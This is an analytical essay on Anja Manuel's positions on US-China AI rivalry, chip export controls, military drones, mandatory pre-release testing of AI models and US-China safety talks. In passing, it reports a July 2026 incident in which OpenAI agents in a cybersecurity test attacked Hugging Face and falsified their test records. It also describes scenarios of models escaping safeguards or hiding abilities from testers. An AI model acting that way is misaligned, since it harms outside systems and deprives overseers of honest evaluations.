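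Her later remarks are also evidence against the forecast. In an interview at the 2026 Forum, summarised in *Entering Era with 'Extreme Cyberwarfare Enabled by AI'* by CISAC, Stanford's security centre, she warned that the race was no longer just about chips and that open models such as DeepSeek's were "nearly as good" as Anthropic's Mythos. That puts them slightly behind, so if China had reached parity in 2025, it would since have lost ground.

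Mythos is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. When it appeared in April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would keep America ahead, but put the lead at only three to six months, according to The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026). Chen and LaMattina's *How Frontier AI Models Reshape US-China Tech Race* reports that in July the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the company said rivalled the leading American ones. In response, the China specialists in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discussed what a Chinese model of Mythos's class "would mean", which suggests they did not think one had arrived.

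A steady lag explains why Manuel's descriptions keep sounding right even though Chinese labs still haven't caught up. If they trail by three to six months, each new Chinese model will come close to an American one that people still regard as the best, while American labs are finishing the next. At the end of 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were still some months behind. How comfortable that lead is depends on how much AI improves in those months, and it has been improving a lot.

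Copying may also partly explain why Chinese models are close to American ones. Semafor's *US grapples with rise of Chinese open-source AI* (2026) reports accusations that Chinese companies train their models on the answers of stronger American ones, a technique called distillation. To the extent that this is true, the Chinese models are as useful as they look, but their makers depend on American work and might not be able to take the lead. Chip controls do little to prevent distillation, because it takes less computing power than discovering the same abilities independently.

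### Computing power is another matter

A country can have good models and still be short of chips. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese industrial policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese companies focus on efficient models and practical uses partly because they lack large-scale computing power and capital. Efficient methods let a lab build an equally capable model with fewer chips, which helps explain how Chinese models can come so close to American ones.

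This supports Manuel's view that the race is not just about chips. But researchers find better methods by running many experiments, most of which fail, and each experiment needs chips. Companies and armies also need chips to run every copy of a finished model they use. A country with few chips can therefore make less use of a good model, however well the model does in tests. Manuel leaves this out when she compares models, which is odd because she thinks the use of AI across society matters as much as its invention.

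### The case for strict controls

Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology policy at Biden's National Security Council and now heads national security policy at Anthropic. He told ChinaTalk in September 2025 that the race to the frontier depends on power, talent and chips, and that China lacks only the chips. If China had those too, he argued, it would be "a much tighter race".

He argued that controls would delay China during the few years in which he expected AI to become transformative, but he did not claim they could stop it from building its own chip industry. He said Beijing decided to end its dependence after the first Trump administration acted against Huawei and its rival ZTE, and would have pursued that goal whatever Washington did next. In one industry after another, he said, China has bought a technology until it could make its own, then pushed out the foreign supplier and competed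 for that supplier's customers elsewhere. He did not think selling China more chips would change this pattern. He wanted to extend the controls to components and to the servicing of chipmaking machines.

Chhabra's argument answers Manuel's complaint about the limits of export controls. A control that fails after five years is still worth having if the most important advances come in the first three. But nobody can observe how China would have done without the controls, so a narrowing gap never counts against the policy. Chhabra's employer sells models that compete with Chinese ones and would gain if its rivals had fewer chips. That does not make him wrong, and Chan's testimony supports him on the shortage of computing power, though Chan also cites a shortage of capital.

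### Do controls build up China's own industry?

Critics reply that controls lead China to develop the competing products they are meant to hold back. Technology editor Reed Albergotti wrote in Semafor that controls help in the short term but do little in the long term, because China wants to be self-sufficient. When Washington blocked Nvidia's H20, Huawei no longer had to compete with that chip for Chinese customers, and some White House officials saw this as a win for Nvidia's Chinese rivals. Manuel's 2019 complaint about Android was similar, though she was concerned about lost American sales rather than new Chinese products.

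Later events fit Chhabra's account better. Once Washington allowed the H20 again, Beijing discouraged companies from buying it. China had also set its target of meeting 70 per cent of its own chip demand years before the 2022 rules. Beijing was therefore not replacing foreign chips only because it had to. Private Chinese companies would rather have bought from Nvidia, but controls may still have sped up the shift by persuading them that Huawei was the safer supplier. On the other side, Emily Harding of the Washington think tank CSIS said that some policymakers felt misled by the argument that selling chips would hold back China's industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026).

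Leaks of chips to China make it harder to judge what export controls have achieved. In May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden regulation on the worldwide sale of AI chips. Quartz (2026) describes concerns that Chinese companies then obtained Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, officials reminded exporters a year later that sales to such subsidiaries had required a licence since November 2023. Tang (2026), in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, promised tighter controls if investigators confirm that such chips reached China, according to Deccan Chronicle's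 *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026).

Someone who shares Manuel's doubts can take this as proof that controls do not work. But it also suggests that Chinese companies badly want American chips because Chinese ones are not yet good or plentiful enough. Either way, it shows a difficulty with her call for narrow controls. A rule may cover only one kind of chip, but to enforce it officials must follow that chip into foreign subsidiaries, rented servers and third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) defends the November rule as a way to stop customers from renting what they may not import. None of the five countries newly subject to licences was on her 2019 list of allies.

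### Are hobbling and running faster really alternatives?

A country can try to widen its lead both by speeding up and by slowing its rival down. Manuel has never said otherwise, and Chhabra also wants faster permits and more power plants for American data centres. Charles Wessner (2026) makes the clearest case for combining the two in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*. He argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and that Washington should pair targeted restrictions with sustained investment at home. His position is close to Manuel's, though he gives controls more credit for delaying China.

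Constraining China and funding American science do compete in politics. In 2023 Manuel reported that some people wanted to cut the science budget because constraining China was cheaper. She was right to object, since holding China back does not produce American discoveries. Controls can also slow the United States, because Beijing can retaliate. In November 2025 Washington suspended for a year a rule extending the Entity List to the affiliates of listed companies. In exchange, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, China suspended its new export controls on rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need.

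Running faster is no substitute for export controls if the goal is for American labs to slow down without losing their lead. That requires holding China back or persuading it to slow down too, and Manuel's comparison to a race leaves out this goal. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the same essay for a global slowdown in AI development and for continued limits on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry answered that all parties should work together.

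Better evidence could narrow the disagreement, but only if the US government first decides what the controls are for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) criticises the government for settling neither the end state it wants nor how to measure success. If the aim is to keep Chinese models behind, the right measure is their lag in months, and the controls have had little visible effect. Computing capacity matters more if the aim is to limit how much AI China can run, and the shortage that Chan described is evidence in the controls' favour.

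The November 2026 rule would test the first aim if it holds and Chinese labs lose much of the computing power they now rent abroad. If the labs then fall a year behind, American chips were keeping them close, and Manuel underrated what controls could do. If they stay three to six months behind without copying American models, she was right about the limits of controls. Huawei's output would help test the critics' claim, but the best evidence would be what Chinese companies buy when both governments leave them free to choose.

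## What does she say about military AI, AI dangers and talks with China?

Manuel's advice to run faster applies to the armed forces as well as laboratories. She wants the Pentagon to buy drones and software much sooner than it does now. She also thinks AI could cause a disaster, so she wants governments to test the largest models and talk to Beijing about the dangers.

### The Pentagon and the iceberg

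On Manuel's July 2025 panel at the Aspen Security Forum, David Petraeus, who had been to Ukraine, said the commander of its forces had told him they used almost 7,000 drones in one day. Petraeus wanted the United States to replace many of its few, expensive and heavily crewed weapons with large numbers of unmanned ones, and he blamed the delay on people with a stake in the old equipment. Manuel agreed, saying that until recently, talking to people at the Pentagon had felt like being on the Titanic: "We see the iceberg and we are not turning."

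She thought the Trump administration, which had brought in technologists from Silicon Valley, was doing better, and she saw a new willingness to "break China", which almost certainly refers to crockery rather than the country. But she offered little evidence of results. When Petraeus interrupted her praise of the administration's purchasing efforts to say that officials were "trying", she agreed that this was "the operative word".

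In the Aspen Security Forum's *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (2023), Manuel listed swarms of killer drones among the dangers of AI. She said the United States had insisted on keeping a human "in the loop", meaning that a person approves each attack, but that Ukraine was close to having drones that could pick a target and strike without one. The war in Ukraine, which she wants the Pentagon to learn from, is pushing armies towards such weapons because jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and autonomous drones don't need that link. She has not explained how the Pentagon could adopt drones as quickly as Ukraine and still have a person approve each attack.

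She is much firmer about nuclear weapons. In 2023 she called an automatic launch "totally terrifying" and proposed that governments begin by agreeing to keep AI out of launch decisions. Mark Esper, on the same panel, also wanted a person in the loop for nuclear decisions, but he would use AI to sift data for signs of an enemy preparing to attack. Manuel's proposal would not necessarily prevent that use, although a president with minutes to decide might depend heavily on the software's output.

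### A "9/11" and a "Chernobyl"

In 2025 Manuel described two ways AI might cause a catastrophe. In a "9/11 of AI", terrorists or other bad actors use a model to do physical harm. She imagined someone building a weapon of mass destruction with the equivalent of a PhD in chemistry, biology and physics "sitting on their shoulders". In a "Chernobyl of AI", the technology itself does the damage, for instance by copying itself or escaping its safeguards. She thought neither was inevitable. Vetting customers may stop a terrorist, but it can't prevent a model from doing damage when an honest customer uses it.

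Her best-known example of misuse needs correcting. She said in 2023 that an AI had come up with 40,000 toxic substances within a couple of hours and had "invented VX". British chemists discovered VX, a nerve agent, in the 1950s, so the software had only rediscovered it. The software also produced only designs, which someone would still have had to turn into chemicals. Because it was a specialised drug-discovery program, the testing of large language models that Manuel proposed a year later would have missed it.

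By 2026 she was more worried about hacking. CISAC quotes her warning that the world was entering an era of "extreme cyberwarfare enabled by AI". If open models are nearly as good as Anthropic's Mythos, as she said in the same interview, attackers can download what they need. Lawfare, a website on national security law, partly supports her. It cites an evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi 2.5, which did about as well on structured cybersecurity tasks as American models released roughly two months earlier. But Kimi was weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the skill that made Mythos alarming. Kimi's maker has since released a stronger model, so this reassurance may already be out of date.

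An incident in July 2026 looks like a small version of the AI Chernobyl Manuel describes. Depp recounts in *Certified Uncertain* that about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked the platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, although they were supposed to work in isolation.

### What would mandatory testing involve?

Manuel proposes testing AI models before companies release them. She made the case in *It's time for limited, mandatory testing for AI*, which the Financial Times published between July and October 2024. She wrote that charlatans in the nineteenth century sold medicines that killed thousands of people, and that governments gradually responded with safety laws and bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). She asked why AI should be any different.

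Her proposal applies to the largest models, and she is concerned with severe risks to national security. On the 2025 panel she named cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and models that get around their own safeguards. She did not list bias, false information or lost jobs, which take up much of the wider debate on AI regulation.

The natural testers would be the AI safety institutes, government bodies that examine advanced models for dangerous abilities. Manuel especially praised Britain's, and said that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had started it "three or four years ago". It dates from November 2023, less than two years before she spoke. She was right that the Trump administration had kept the American institute, but the administration had also reorganised it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Tech Policy Press mentions industry sources who thought the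 institute had lost influence. Britain had renamed its own the AI Security Institute. Brookings suggests that the new name may signal a shift from existential risk towards national security and crime, which would bring the British institute's focus closer to Manuel's list.

The testers' power would depend on how seriously one takes the comparison with drugs. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define the FDA's approach as compulsory testing plus a veto. The company must run experiments, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may move to the next stage of research or sell the product. Each power strengthens the other, since companies test more thoroughly when the regulator can refuse them. Testing without a veto is much milder. When Manuel wrote, an order by President Biden already required developers to report some test results, but a bad result did not block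 a release. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

Manuel's phrase "mandatory testing" could mean either policy. The drug analogy suggests a veto, because nobody may sell a drug that the FDA has rejected. Yet on the 2025 panel she praised voluntary tests. She did not discuss what should happen to a model that fails, so it is hard to say how strict her proposal is.

She conceded that an FDA for AI "may be a blunt metaphor", and credited the point to the AI Now Institute, a research group whose reservations go further than hers. The AI Now Institute (2024) concluded that drug-style approval best suits particular uses of AI, such as a product for one purpose. It thought the difficulties might be intractable for the general models underneath, because nobody can list all the possible harms in advance. Manuel wants to test those general models, but her short list of risks is a fair reply, since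 a tester can check whether a model helps people make nerve agents without first listing everything else it might do.

Carpenter and Ezell also point out that an AI product is harder to define than a drug, which is an identifiable molecule, and that several companies may share in building and running it. With drugs, regulators also know where to look for most of the trouble, such as liver damage. But Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works better in an industry with a manageable number of firms, which favours Manuel because few companies can afford to build frontier models.

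### The objections to testing

The tests were immature when Manuel wrote. A few months earlier, Henshall (2024), in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, had called them far from ready. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins, says in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that researchers still cannot tell when they have tested a model enough to call it safe. Hadfield sees this as a reason to require testing, because a guaranteed market for tests would draw money and talent into the science.

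Hadfield backs the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Licensed private organisations would test the most powerful models against a standard that CAISI sets with other agencies and outside experts. If the testers found a product too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. This would settle the question Manuel left open and give a judge the veto. Hadfield helped devise the scheme, so she is not neutral about it. A court would also have to rule on the same immature evidence.

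Jeffrey Depp, writing for the conservative Committee for Justice, opposes any such checkpoint. He points out that the agents in the July incident falsified part of their own test record, and argues that no finite set of tests can prove a model safe everywhere. He is right about that, but he also observes that clinical trials cannot prove a drug safe for every patient. A test can still reveal a dangerous ability, even if passing it proves little. The falsified records are a more serious problem for Manuel, because they mean that a model might hide what the tester is looking for.

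Depp also fears that the rules would protect large companies, which can pay for lawyers and compliance staff. This criticism applies less to Manuel's version, which would exempt start-ups with small models. Her version would still burden anyone trying to build their first frontier model, and officials might lower the threshold over time.

Delay is the objection most closely tied to China. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar period of voluntary review, which models would be required to pass once the tests prove reliable, according to Marcus in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*. If Chinese labs trail by three to six months, 30 days is between a sixth and a third of the American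 lead. The lead would probably shrink by less than that, since a lab can keep developing its next model while officials examine the last one.

### American law in late 2026

As of September 2026, federal testing before release was still voluntary, and the June order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. California, New York and Illinois required developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, which in Hadfield's view leaves companies to evaluate themselves. The European Union was stricter and required developers of models that pose systemic risk to test them and report serious incidents.

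Washington could not easily have imposed Manuel's plan by decree. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found it unclear what authority would let a president require vetting, and proposed a voluntary trial period instead. Others, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted more than that. Its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) cited the companies' agreements with CAISI as a sign that the industry itself no longer thought its own discretion was enough.

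Yet the government did use export controls to stop a release that June. Fortune (2026) reports that an order of 11 June suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to take them off the market. Anthropic disputed the danger, and Hadfield complained that there was no neutral way to settle the matter. The episode is a good argument for Manuel's proposal. Officials who believe a model is dangerous will look for some power to block it, and with a known test the developer would at least know what it had to pass.

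### Why talk to Beijing?

A testing law for the American market cannot stop a Chinese lab from publishing a dangerous open-weight model, so Manuel's interest in talks with Beijing matters to her domestic safety plans as well as to her diplomacy.

In 2023 she argued that the United States was ahead in AI and should be "magnanimous". She cited a precedent from 1946, when the United States alone had the nuclear bomb and proposed giving the United Nations some control over nuclear technology. The first real arms-control treaty came only in 1963, and she concluded that governments should start early even if agreement takes years.

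The precedent is less encouraging than she made it sound. The Soviet Union turned down the American offer, tested its own bomb in 1949 and signed the treaty only after the Cuban missile crisis. This suggests that rivals agree once they are closer to equal and badly frightened, and that generosity from the leader may achieve little. Manuel's appeal to magnanimity also fits poorly with her statement two years later that China was about to reach parity. Shared fear would be a better basis for talks, and by 2025 she appealed to it more, saying that Chinese scientists were "also deeply worried".

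She puts much of her hope in Track Two dialogue, unofficial talks between experts and former officials. On Possible's *Anja Manuel on AI, China, and national security* (2025), a podcast co-hosted by LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, she recommended these talks to build trust while official relations were strained. The conversation also covered AI treaties and how to make a cyber treaty work. She has an institutional interest in such talks because the Aspen Strategy Group hosts its own, according to the Aspen Institute's *The New Battlefield; AI and the Future of Global Warfare* (2024).

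Her best example is the pledge on nuclear launch decisions. She said in 2023 that a private dialogue involving the retired general John Allen had already produced an agreement on it with Chinese participants. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Their statement shows that the two governments could agree on the point she had picked as the easiest. It does not prove that the private talks caused the agreement, because American diplomats were pursuing the same commitment. Checking that the governments keep to it may be harder. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's arms-control chief, said on the 2023 panel that methods for verifying limits on AI were "not there yet".

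Brookings (2026) describes another unofficial US–China channel, on AI and national security, that had run for seven years. R. David Edelman, who took part, thought mutual anxiety about AI united the two sides more than anything else. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that by September 2026 a network of think tanks and universities was holding such unofficial meetings ahead of a Trump–Xi summit.

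### The official talks and their sceptics

The US and Chinese governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Mythos then put the subject back on the agenda, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and their governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety but had announced few details two months later, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) discusses the plans, which by November included a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel for communicating about incidents. These arrangements do not in themselves limit what either country may build.

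Sceptics doubt that talks will lead to more. Beijing knows that Washington wants them and can withhold them to show displeasure, as it did in July 2024 by suspending nuclear arms-control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. The governments may also disagree about how soon the most dangerous systems will arrive, and they can hardly negotiate limits on systems that one of them does not expect. Jake Sullivan favoured guardrails but said on the podcast republished by 80,000 Hours that no "grand bargain" would end the competition.

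Manuel hopes talks will build trust, but other supporters of dialogue have different aims. Jeannette Chu, a former export-control attaché in Beijing, told an audience in July 2026 that talks help Washington see what China is doing, including its weaknesses and how to exploit them. That is a sensible reason for an American official to attend, but it also gives Chinese officials good reason to say little. Building trust would require both sides to reveal more than Chu's approach would encourage.

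### Can a country race and cooperate on safety?

When the Aspen collection came out in 2024, Manuel said it had shown that it was possible "to both innovate and regulate responsibly". This is plainly true of some measures. Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions doesn't slow research, and an emergency channel between the two governments doesn't put either country behind. Both governments would also suffer if terrorists used a model to make a biological weapon, so they share an interest in testing models for that ability. Cyber tools are harder to regulate because each government wants capabilities that it would like to deny to others.

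The aims conflict when safety takes time. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations describes a "trilemma" in which Washington must encourage innovation, prevent a security catastrophe and reassure an anxious public. In September 2026, Trump responded to industry leaders' calls for a slower pace by announcing a new agency, the AI Force. Lee (2026) writes in *Dark models* that opponents of a voluntary slowdown feared its effect on competition with China. Manuel herself advises moving fast, although her Chernobyl scenario becomes more likely if companies hurry.

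Common rules would ease the conflict. If both countries tested their largest models for about the same time, neither would fall behind because of testing, and a Chinese open-weight model would be tested before release, while its maker could still withhold it. But each side would have to believe the other's results, and a convincing test of a model's hacking ability would show a rival how good that model was. The two governments could start by sharing test methods, but not models or scores.
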